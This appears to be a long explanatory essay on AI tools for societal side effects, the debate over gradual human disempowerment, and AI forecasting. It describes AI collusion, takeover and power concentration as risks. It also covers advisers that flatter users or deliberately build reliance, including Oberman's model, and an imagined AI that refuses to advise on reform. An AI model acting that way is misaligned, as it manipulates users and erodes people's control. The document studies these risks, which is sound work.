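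Help with group discussions is closer to being practical. An AI system would interview 3 to 300 people separately, map where they agree and disagree, and propose statements or next steps for them to approve or criticise. A company about to automate a department could use it to find out which new roles its staff would accept. The employees would still need some power to make management act on the answer.

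Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also include systems that monitor how people use AI without exposing individuals. One existing example is Anthropic's Clio, which uses AI to summarise and group conversations so that researchers can see patterns without reading individual chats.

The tools for specific risks are automated AI safety research, better information security and systems that detect dangerous viruses. None of them targets a social side effect, but similar tools could. A classifier could detect growing dependence on an AI companion, and another system could produce and test versions of a model that flatter users less. Unlike a better forecast, these tools could lead directly to a change in the product, if the company wanted to make it.

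### How to make the tools arrive sooner

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people could realistically bring the most profitable tools forward by a few weeks or months, and some tools that the market neglects by many months or even years. They do not expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades. When AI is improving quickly, a short lead can change the order in which helpful and harmful capabilities arrive. For example, if a test for emotional dependence is ready in time, a developer can use it on a much more absorbing AI companion before release rather than six months later, when millions of people may already be attached.

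One way to gain time is to collect training data and create benchmarks, which are standard tests of performance. Developers tend to improve what they can measure, and a reliable score also lets a model learn from huge numbers of automated attempts. For companion apps, psychologists might label conversations, with the users' consent, by whether the chatbot encouraged or discouraged contact with other people.

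Another is to build better software around existing models, for instance by giving them tools or splitting a task into steps. The next model may make this work obsolete, but it is still worthwhile if it helps during a critical period. Computing power also matters, because AI companies and governments will increasingly decide which research advances by choosing what their computers work on. Some obstacles have little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface, weak privacy protection or an institution that is not ready to use the tool. For example, even an accurate dependence detector may achieve very little if no health service has approved it.

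Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt estimated in 2025 that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be concentrating on such tools, and that the figure could later exceed half. They prefer speeding up good uses of AI to slowing down bad ones. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons for this preference. The first is that almost everybody welcomes a useful tool, while delaying a technology creates opponents. The second is that speeding up is easier, because one team can build a tool without anyone's agreement, but if one team holds back a technology, another may develop it.

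This is a sensible argument about where a small group can have the most effect, but it is less convincing as a complete strategy for side effects. A better detector does not make a company withdraw a profitable product, so somebody may still have to slow the product down. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour some slowing, for example through mandatory testing before release. More surprisingly, they suggest speeding up progress on algorithms now, so that the rapid period starts earlier, change is spread over a longer time, and the fastest part is less extreme. This seems risky for side effects that have already begun, because people would have even less time to respond to them.

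### Objections to building tools early

Critics can object that companies will build useful tools, such as a forecasting service, if customers will pay for them, so a charity that builds one first may only displace commercial work. Better models may also make the charity's work worthless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. In the appendices, Forethought accepts that large and lasting gains are hard to achieve. But it points out that the market might take a year or two to catch up, and that a short gain can be enough if it comes at a crucial time. It recommends building tools with little commercial demand, and things like good datasets that will remain useful when the models change.

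This answer works better for side effects than for many of the tools in the paper. Investors will pay for good forecasts, but a companion company has little reason to buy a system that flags its most loyal customers' use as a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about the market because they assume that users will prefer honest and reliable models when companies compete openly. That is probably true when people want help with their taxes, but much less certain when they want comfort or praise, which is where flattery and dependence do most harm.

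The work might also speed up AI in general, including its dangerous capabilities. Forethought thinks this effect would be very small for tools such as automated negotiation, which are far from the core of AI development and might draw talented people away from it. For tools with a larger effect, such as automated research, it says people should weigh the downsides of faster progress against the benefit of having the tool earlier. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that training a model to do well on one benchmark can improve it at other tasks, and they prefer benchmarks where this happens less.

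For tools that address social side effects, misuse seems a bigger danger than speeding up AI progress. A careful company could use a classifier that recognises growing attachment to decide when to step in, but a less careful one could use the same score to train its chatbot to increase attachment. This risk is a reason to have independent researchers or regulators run the classifier too, but not a reason to avoid building it, because companies can already measure how long people stay in an app.

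Collusion is the most serious worry about coordination tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that such tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, or lock humanity into decisions before it is wise enough to make them. Forethought later listed price-setting, crime rings, coup plots and collusion between AI companies against everybody else as possible uses. It still expects some versions to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against these abuses. It therefore supports only designs that favour defence. This reply is reasonable in principle but incomplete, because Forethought says it is not yet confident which designs those are.

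*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes evidence that AI agents can develop collusive strategies like those in human markets. It proposes adapting the measures people already use against cartels, including penalties, lenient treatment for whistleblowers, audits and better market design. These measures are harder to apply to AI agents because it may be unclear which agent is responsible when many start to coordinate, and because owners can easily copy or modify their agents.

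It can also be hard to tell useful coordination from collusion. If AI companion companies agreed to make their products less absorbing, they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they sell, which competition authorities normally view with suspicion. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from working together on safety even when this would clearly be beneficial, and examines how US policy could allow such collaboration. A secret AI mediator would increase suspicion because outsiders could not tell whether the companies had also discussed prices. Publishing the agreement and letting a regulator audit the mediator would give up some secrecy but make the agreement much easier to defend.

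### What people had built and funded by late 2026

The Future of Life Foundation, which had supported Cotton-Barratt's work, paid for some of the first projects. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025 and offered each participant $25,000 to $50,000 to develop a pilot tool for reasoning or coordination. One of the people involved later wrote, in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, that several projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, but that further fellowships were uncertain. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in Kindora's database of funders, lists a 2025 grant of about $25 million from the institute to establish and fund the foundation. Another funder, the Foresight Institute, used its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* to ask for proposals on cooperation between people and AI agents, and on keeping people in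 control as they delegate more.

Forethought itself mostly contributed designs for tools, aiming to encourage other people to build them. *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools for public reasoning, and *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) adds others for personal decisions, planning and coordination.

One of the five tools already partly exists. On the social network X, users can write "community notes" that correct or add context to a post, and X shows a note if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. In late 2025, AI programs began to write some of these notes, while people continued to approve them. AI can write notes faster, so a correction can appear before a false claim has spread widely. Forethought reports that people find some of the AI-written notes helpful, which is encouraging but does not show how much harm they prevented. It estimates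 that each note would cost between one and ten cents, so covering widely read posts would be cheap.

A tool that marks misleading language as people read would cost much more. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page, and that checking a sentence takes five requests to a model, each using 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process). That comes to 3 million tokens an hour, which would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. Paying this much could be worthwhile when reading a government report, but not for everything a person reads.

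The design most relevant to side effects is a public set of tests for bias, flattery and manipulation in AI models. A tester could ask a model a question where one answer would please the user, then change the question so that the opposite answer would. If the model changes its answer too, it is flattering the user. Developers could use the results to train these behaviours out of their models, and journalists could publish rankings. Forethought expects that most people will never look at the rankings, but hopes that bad publicity will influence companies.

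Forethought also proposes a tool it calls a guardian angel, which would run in the background and warn people when they were about to do something they might regret. It could detect that somebody had cancelled dinner with friends for the third time to stay at home with a chatbot. But it would have to monitor that person closely, and if they came to rely on its warnings, it would start to resemble the AI in Amodei's example that tells people what to do and say.

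Most of these tools will do little good unless many people use them, and Forethought admits that most people will not seek them out. Users of AI companions are probably even less likely to, because someone who enjoys an app has little reason to install another one that criticises it. Forethought mainly suggests building the tools into platforms people already use, or giving them to experts who advise others. People may also not trust the tools. In the discussion on Forethought's newsletter, the person who reported on the fellowship projects wrote that tests for bias and flattery would help, but that a lack of trust in the models may still hold up some applications. A reader replied that even if a model were perfectly fair, half the public might think it was biased to the left and the other half to the right. The reader suggested building a separate model for these tools and making all its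 training data public.

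## The dispute over gradual disempowerment: whether honest AI advisers would be enough

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that by the time aligned AI can help, people may have too little influence left to use it. This could happen without anyone seizing power, as companies, governments and ordinary people replace human work with AI through individually sensible decisions, until people can no longer steer their society. Critics reply that honest AI would tell people where this was leading and they would stop it, which is very close to Amodei's hope. By October 2026 the paper's argument had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

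### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and his colleagues argue that institutions treat people well now partly because people can deliberately control them, for example by voting out a government or no longer buying a product. They put more weight on a less visible reason, which is that economies, states and cultures cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even selfish leaders have some reason to keep the population healthy and educated. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

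AI could remove the need for people, starting in the economy. Economists object that there is always some job a person can do at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks employing people may become more trouble than it is worth. Firms don't hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour, and once machines are better at surgery, a hospital that let a human operate would look reckless. Investors would also lose interest in universities, because educating people would no longer be profitable.

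A state funded by taxes on AI companies loses little when its citizens strike, emigrate or leave school early. The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which live on oil or other resources and depend less on their people's work. Duvenaud adds that citizens who live on state payments can get richer only by campaigning for bigger payments. A government under that constant pressure has a reason to reduce its citizens' influence over it.

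Culture is the hardest part of the argument to picture. In the past, a society whose customs badly harmed its members tended to lose out to other societies. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex, and which did not last. If machines do the work, a culture can be bad for people and still be rich and powerful. AI will also produce much of what people read and watch, and many people will spend hours a day talking to it.

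Each of these failures makes the others harder to repair. If wages disappear, the state could tax AI and share out the money, but the companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that the change is good. In a follow-up post, *Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares the usual discussion to a shell game. People say the state will step in if the economy stops serving people, and when asked what keeps the state honest, they point to culture or back to the economy.

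The last step of the argument is that aligning each AI system does not stop the process. Duvenaud's example is short online videos. Many viewers regret the time they spend on them, and the people who make them know they are producing clickbait, but anyone who switches to long educational videos loses their audience. Even if all these people had perfectly loyal AIs, the market would still reward clickbait. Kulveit and his colleagues conclude that aligning AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises their suggestions as estimating how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from having too much influence, and strengthening human influence.

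### Mowshowitz's two phases

Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the paper and divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they enter Phase 2, where they have to find a stable way to keep control of the future, or give up control in a way that still turns out well for them. He expects people to fail at Phase 2 by default, because at every level those who hand more decisions to AI will beat those who hand over fewer.

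Mowshowitz also thinks Phase 2 needs more cooperation than Phase 1, because pausing AI development would involve a small number of companies, while preventing the overuse of AI would involve every firm, ministry and household that could gain an advantage from it. If people cannot manage a pause, he sees no reason to expect them to manage the harder task.

One reader objected that the two phases overlap. Governments and companies already feel pressure to build AI before their rivals do, and this makes it harder to build AI safely.

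### The case for honest advisers

Tom Davidson gives the fullest reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson, who has also studied how people might use AI to stage a coup, thinks a coup or an AI takeover could be irreversible by the time anyone noticed it. Gradual disempowerment would take longer, so people could watch it develop, understand it much better than they do today, and use powerful AI to respond. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on it for later.

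Davidson also doubts that people would lose their economic power. If human work becomes worthless and AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%. As long as people have the money, they also decide which cultural products sell. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

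Davidson's strongest point is about the few dozen people who run the most important states and AI companies. If alignment has worked, each of them can have a truthful AI assistant that tells them their current course leads to disaster. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would still end up powerless.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar case in the comments under the paper's forum post. He expects leaders to ask AI what would happen under various forms of government and to reject any that would leave them without power. They would not need to cooperate, because each would be protecting their own position. Greenblatt relies partly on the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that if everyone has an equally capable and loyal AI, each person's AI can copy whatever works for others. Each person should then keep roughly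 the share of wealth they started with.

Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, named three conditions under which he thinks people would stay in control. AI systems must be aligned well enough that their makers can prevent serious lying, they must not have strong property rights before people are confident in them, and there must be no war so desperate that risking humanity's destruction seems worthwhile. He agreed that if any of these conditions failed, the feedback loops described in the paper would make it hard for society to recover.

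Both sides accept that wealth and power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, but Davidson doubts that those people would lose their power too. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves every human powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Whether this small group keeps its power matters a great deal for human survival, but much less for most citizens, who could lose their jobs and political influence either way.

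### Whom the AI serves

In a comment under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that alignment would be enough. His argument concerns AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. Davidson answered that even with such AI, he would worry far less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

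Kulveit expects the most important AI systems to serve institutions rather than individuals, so that an AI running a tax office will follow the office's aims. He thinks the people at the top of large organisations already serve those organisations as much as they direct them. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for kings who had a real say in the rates and could spend the money. The authority's name still refers to the king, but he no longer decides anything about the revenue.

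Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, a later revolt drove out James II, and the kings who gave up power peacefully had seen what happened to the others. The correction is fair and makes the case look more like an ordinary struggle for power than Kulveit intended. But the example still shows that income can formally belong to someone while other people decide how to spend it, which is a problem for Davidson's claim that owning capital will protect people.

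Kulveit sees a dilemma for governments too. If their AI serves the state, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. Kulveit's view of leaders as servants of their organisations is a partial answer. That view seems plausible for a minister constrained by procedure and party, but less so for a founder who holds most of the votes in a company.

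A common proposal is to give every person their own AI representative. The original paper recommended developing these, but *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post from Kulveit's research group, argues that they would help only a little. Suppose individuals now hold 60% of the power, and companies and states hold 20% each. If everyone gets an AI, companies and states will too, and theirs will be better because they can pay for more computing. Someone suing a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but they are still human, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. A cheap personal model would have much less chance against the best model running with full computing resources.

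The post adds that an organisation can design its AI systems to share information and work together, while the representatives of millions of individuals serve people who want different things. It concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful. This is sensible, but it relies on the state, which is one of the institutions that the paper predicts will stop serving people. A commenter suggested a more specific design, in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful representative and all of them debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. Equal computing power would deal with the lawsuit problem only inside that parliament.

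It is also uncertain whether AI representatives would be loyal to the people they represent. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that governments will have good reasons to stop AI from helping people build bombs, and will then have to decide whether it may help with hate speech, effective protests and coups. He fears that governments will have AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions".

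*Shell Games and Flinches* applies the same worry to the plan to leave the problem to better AI. Companies and states will choose what that AI is used for, and by then weaker AI will already have changed them. For example, a companion app company might use ordinary AI for five years to test which messages keep people subscribed. Its managers would learn to treat subscriptions as proof that users are happy. When a much wiser model became available, they would probably give it the same target. Davidson replies that millions of AI researchers could quickly fix such half-aligned systems. That may be true if someone in charge sees a problem and assigns them to it.

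### When people know and do not act

Duvenaud calls aligned advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts whether good advice leads to action when many people have to act together. Before the First World War, many could see that war was coming, and their efforts to prevent it sometimes made it more likely. Companies grow more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone inside them can see it happening. In a comment replying to Greenblatt, Duvenaud said the question he would most like to settle is whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Nobody has good evidence either way. AI diplomats, for example, might end an arms race, or they might invent cleverer threats and make a compromise harder to trust.

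People may also fail to ask for good advice or to follow it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on the paper's forum post that Hugo Chávez, then president of Venezuela, could have consulted the best economists in the world, who would have told him that price controls would do damage. He either did not ask or did not listen. Byrnes proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences will not supply the wisdom they lack. An official who wants to avoid embarrassment will ask which decision is safest for their career, and an honest AI can answer truthfully. Developers could build an AI that pushes users towards wiser questions, but they would then be deciding what counts as wise.

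Davidson made a similar point when he argued the opposing view as strongly as he could. People might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. A few companies would still sell truthful AI, but most people would treat its warnings as an attack from the other side. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He reasoned that customers need AI to be truthful wherever they can check its answers, and that this honesty may carry over to the rest, although comfort and praise are hard to check.

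Some people will understand the warning and still have a reason to ignore it. A defender of the paper described two competing teams of people and AI. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while those in team B ask for the same on the condition that they stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, team A wins and its people lose control. Greenblatt asked why both teams could not survive.

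The answer depends heavily on how much keeping people in charge slows growth. Suppose the teams start out equal and A's resources grow by 10% a year. If human control lowers B's growth rate by one percentage point, B's share of the total falls from 50% to about 39% over 50 years, which is a tolerable loss. If it lowers the rate by five points, B's share falls to about 9%. Greenblatt's optimism is reasonable in the first case, and the paper's pessimism in the second. Research that reduces how much human oversight slows growth would therefore help even if nobody's motives improved.

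One of the paper's co-authors added that some leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power in exchange for losing control of their AI afterward. Others might want to cooperate but fail to agree on how to divide the gains, and a more accurate warning would not change either outcome.

### A state funded by taxes on AI

Suppose a country gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on AI companies. Most adults have no job and live on a monthly state payment. They still vote, and each has an honest, capable AI adviser. The largest AI company threatens to move abroad unless the government halves the company's tax. The government agrees, plans to freeze the monthly payment, and proposes to let an AI system set future budgets because the system can respond to such threats within hours.

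Optimists think the advisers could show every voter, within a day, how much the freeze would cost them over ten years and how little their vote would count once the new system set the budget. Ministers would hear from their own advisers that they were giving away their jobs. The advisers could also draft a better law and find the wording that most people would support. Davidson has suggested one such law, under which the state would give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. After some years, people would have an income that did not depend on each year's budget.

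Kulveit would ask who protects those investments. They depend on the state enforcing property rights, and the state no longer needs the owners for anything. Someone replying on his behalf in the discussion noted that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Everyone in this country is in the pensioner's position and cannot threaten to strike. The neighbouring country's citizens have equally honest advisers and are just as afraid of losing revenue, so it is offering the company a lower tax.

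The advisers might also divide the voters. A parent's adviser would favour payments for children, while a retired person's would favour payments that rise with age. Even if the citizens did unite, the law might limit what the advisers could tell them. Kulveit imagines an AI that politely tells its user that people are losing control and that only massive government reform would help. It then explains that it cannot advise on anything that might destabilise the government, and offers mental health tips.

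Today's pensioners are partial evidence for the optimists. They live on state payments and few employers need their work, yet they still have plenty of political influence. But most of them have children whose work the economy needs, and they paid into the system for decades. Norway grew rich on oil and remained democratic, but it had a strong democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work. Nobody has yet observed a democracy in which almost no one's work is needed.

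The advisers' warnings are most useful while people still have bargaining power. If wages supply half of government revenue, a general strike would cripple the government, and voters could use that power to write the investment scheme into the constitution. If wages supply only 5%, people who hear the same warning have only the law and the habits of officials to protect them. This counts against Davidson's advice to leave the problem until later. Gradual disempowerment may fail the tests for deferral, because the best opportunity to prevent it may pass before the most capable advisers exist. People have more time to notice a slow process, but they may have lost the means to respond by the time it is obvious.

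### Whether following good advice means losing control

If everyone in this country did whatever their adviser recommended, they might keep their payments and their votes, but some people would say they had lost control anyway. Oberman (2026) states this worry mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. His example is a driver who asks an AI for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot find the way alone. The driver's goals have not changed, and no single piece of advice did any harm.

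Oberman uses ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange, it changes according to this rule:

new ε = (1 − δ) × old ε + η × (1 − old ε)

Here η measures how strongly a message encourages reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. Suppose a person initially follows the advice 10% of the time (ε = 10%), η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02. After one exchange, ε rises to about 19%. After ten it is about 63%, and it eventually levels off at 83%.

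Oberman defines a person's power as the outcomes they can still guarantee whatever the adviser says. He proves that this power never increases as ε rises, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. He also shows when an adviser that gains from each user's approval will start to encourage reliance. In his example, the AI's best strategy is just to answer questions if a session lasts fifteen rounds, but to build reliance if it lasts sixteen. A safety check at launch would miss this because ε is still low then. A firm cap on the adviser's influence limits how much the person can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

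Power in this sense falls even if the adviser is kind, because it is defined by what a hostile adviser could do. Oberman's separate measure of total loss counts benevolence in the adviser's favor. The two measures fit the two sides of the dispute quite well. Someone who cares mainly about results will be content if the advice is good, while someone who cares about independence will object that the advised person's good life depends on another's goodwill.

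Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French political writer, worried about a government that was mild and caring but sought to keep its citizens "in perpetual childhood". *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies his description to AI and argues that even an AI system with a correct idea of human welfare may have little reason to avoid weakening people's ability to overrule it. If so, making the AI care about people would not be enough, and its designers would also have to give it a reason to preserve that ability.

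Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. People also defer to doctors and pilots without losing their freedom. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, also distinguishes deference from one kind of disempowerment. A reader discussing Mowshowitz's essay compared the right kind of AI to prosthetic legs, which let people go where they want, and the wrong kind to a sedan chair, in which others carry them.

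Deferring to a doctor is a free choice partly because the patient can get a second opinion, refuse the treatment and change doctors. The same conditions seem right for AI advisers, and people should also keep enough skill to notice bad advice. Oberman's model leaves out the important possibility that a person may learn from the advice and then make a different plan. A driver advised to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. An adviser that explained its reasons would make this easier, and people could rely on it heavily without becoming helpless. But it would take longer to answer, so many users might choose a quicker one.

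## How well AI predicts events and people

An honest AI adviser is useful only if its warnings are accurate. By late 2026, AI systems could forecast events in politics, business and science about as well as top human forecasters, and researchers were using language models to imitate people's survey answers. A company could use both abilities to look for harm before it launches a product. But most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from questions that have clear answers within months, which few questions about side effects have.

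### How an AI forecaster works

Suppose the makers of a companion app want to know whether a national survey in two years will find that at least 20% of teenagers talk to an AI companion every day. An AI forecaster searches for evidence, such as earlier surveys, download figures and news of planned restrictions. A language model uses this material to estimate a probability. The system repeats the estimate several times, often with different models, and combines the results. If five runs give probabilities of 22%, 25%, 30%, 31% and 70%, the median is 30%, so one badly mistaken run has little effect on the forecast.

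Metaculus, a forecasting platform that holds tournaments for AI "bots", runs simple bots of its own. Each one searches the internet, makes five forecasts with the same instructions and submits a combined answer. Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come true. The model must also give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most tournament questions, but it could mislead a forecaster about side effects, which often appear because something has changed quickly.

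The start-up Cassi AI has a more elaborate system. It breaks a question into smaller ones, filters the evidence by relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to analyse their reasoning before producing a final estimate. Such systems are cheap to run. The makers of the best bots in one late-2025 tournament reported spending about $1.40 per question. At that price, a company could get estimates for 200 possible harms for less than $300.

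### The Brier score

Researchers usually measure a forecaster's accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, their Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions because a single good score could be luck.

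Forecasters get the best score, on average, by stating what they really believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and is right about that, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90% to sound more confident, their expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

Some subjects are also much easier to predict than others. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the best human forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, score 0.13 points better than they would by always answering 50%. In sports, prediction markets beat that baseline by only 0.04. Social harms could be as hard to predict as sports results, in which case even an excellent forecaster would give only a modest warning.

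### Results against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. It uses "market" questions from forecasting platforms and "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. Early in 2026, its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up that November.

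In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

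Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for the old baseline becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The human score on market questions is also based on only 57 resolved questions.

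Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 decision, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the AI's estimate at one point fell below 90%.

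Metaculus avoids some of these problems. Its ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions as the bots in the same week, and they can discuss them with each other. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for a team of the ten best bots in each season:

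| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26 the difference is about 0.3%, far too small to separate from luck. But the best individual humans are still ahead, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the score fell to −12.08.

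*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest that August. Its author, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but has changed his mind. He works with a company that makes one of these agents, so he has an interest in the result, but the leaderboard is public. The Metaculus results suggest that AI is now close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. They are better evidence than ForecastBench because the human forecasts are recent.

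### Leakage

Metaculus has to wait months for its questions to resolve. Testing a model on past events is much faster, but the model may have learned the outcome during training or may find it in a search, a problem called leakage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, but those questions had already resolved. Its developers estimated that leaked information affected 1.65% of the search results. They also ran a live trial, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system differed from the market.

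One remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with several models from 2024. In one task, the researchers told a model that it was, for example, September 2022 and asked for a technology company's share price exactly a year later. They included only prices the model could recall when asked directly, and counted a forecast as leaked if it differed from the real price by less than 3% of the price on the pretended date.

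Without further instructions, about 87% of the forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o leaked later information. When the researchers explicitly told it not to use such information, the rate dropped to 7%, but its forecasts also moved much further from those that human analysts had made at the time, with the average gap rising from about 72 to 491. The model had mostly stopped giving the real price, but it had not become a sensible forecaster. Given the same instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still leaked 44% of the time.

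Another task used disasters and other surprises that nobody could have dated in advance, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. GPT-4o gave the exact day in 67% of cases when told to pretend it was a week before the event, and in 12% when told to pretend it was a year before. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a tester still cannot easily tell whether a good forecast came from reasoning or memory.

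A more reliable remedy is to train a model only on text from before a cut-off date, so that later knowledge cannot influence its predictions. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of models, each trained only on text available by a given date. Such models would allow a direct test of whether AI can foresee side effects. A researcher could train one on text up to 2006 and ask how smartphones would change teenagers' social lives, or train one on text up to 1908 and ask about the effects of the car, Collingridge's example.

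A model trained only on text from before 1908 would have much less to learn from than a modern one, so it would be weaker, and its failure would be little evidence of what today's AI can do. Later editions and wrongly dated documents can also reveal later events to the model. Asking it whether lead in petrol will harm children gives away part of the answer, because the question tells it which of many possible effects to worry about. A fair test would ask the model to list the effects it expects, then count both the ones that came true and the false alarms.

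### Simulated people

A company may want to know how different people will respond to a product, which event forecasts don't cover. Researchers can describe a person to a language model and instruct it to answer questions as that person would. Doing this with thousands of descriptions gives them a simulated survey panel that costs very little and can answer long surveys without fatigue.

The best-known early test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model, which answered a long social survey as that person. The model picked the person's actual answer about 69% of the time. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's headline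 figure of 85%, compared with about 71% for models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex.

Later work was less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared real people's answers with those of their simulated versions across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones and were more accurate for people who were well educated, well paid and politically moderate.

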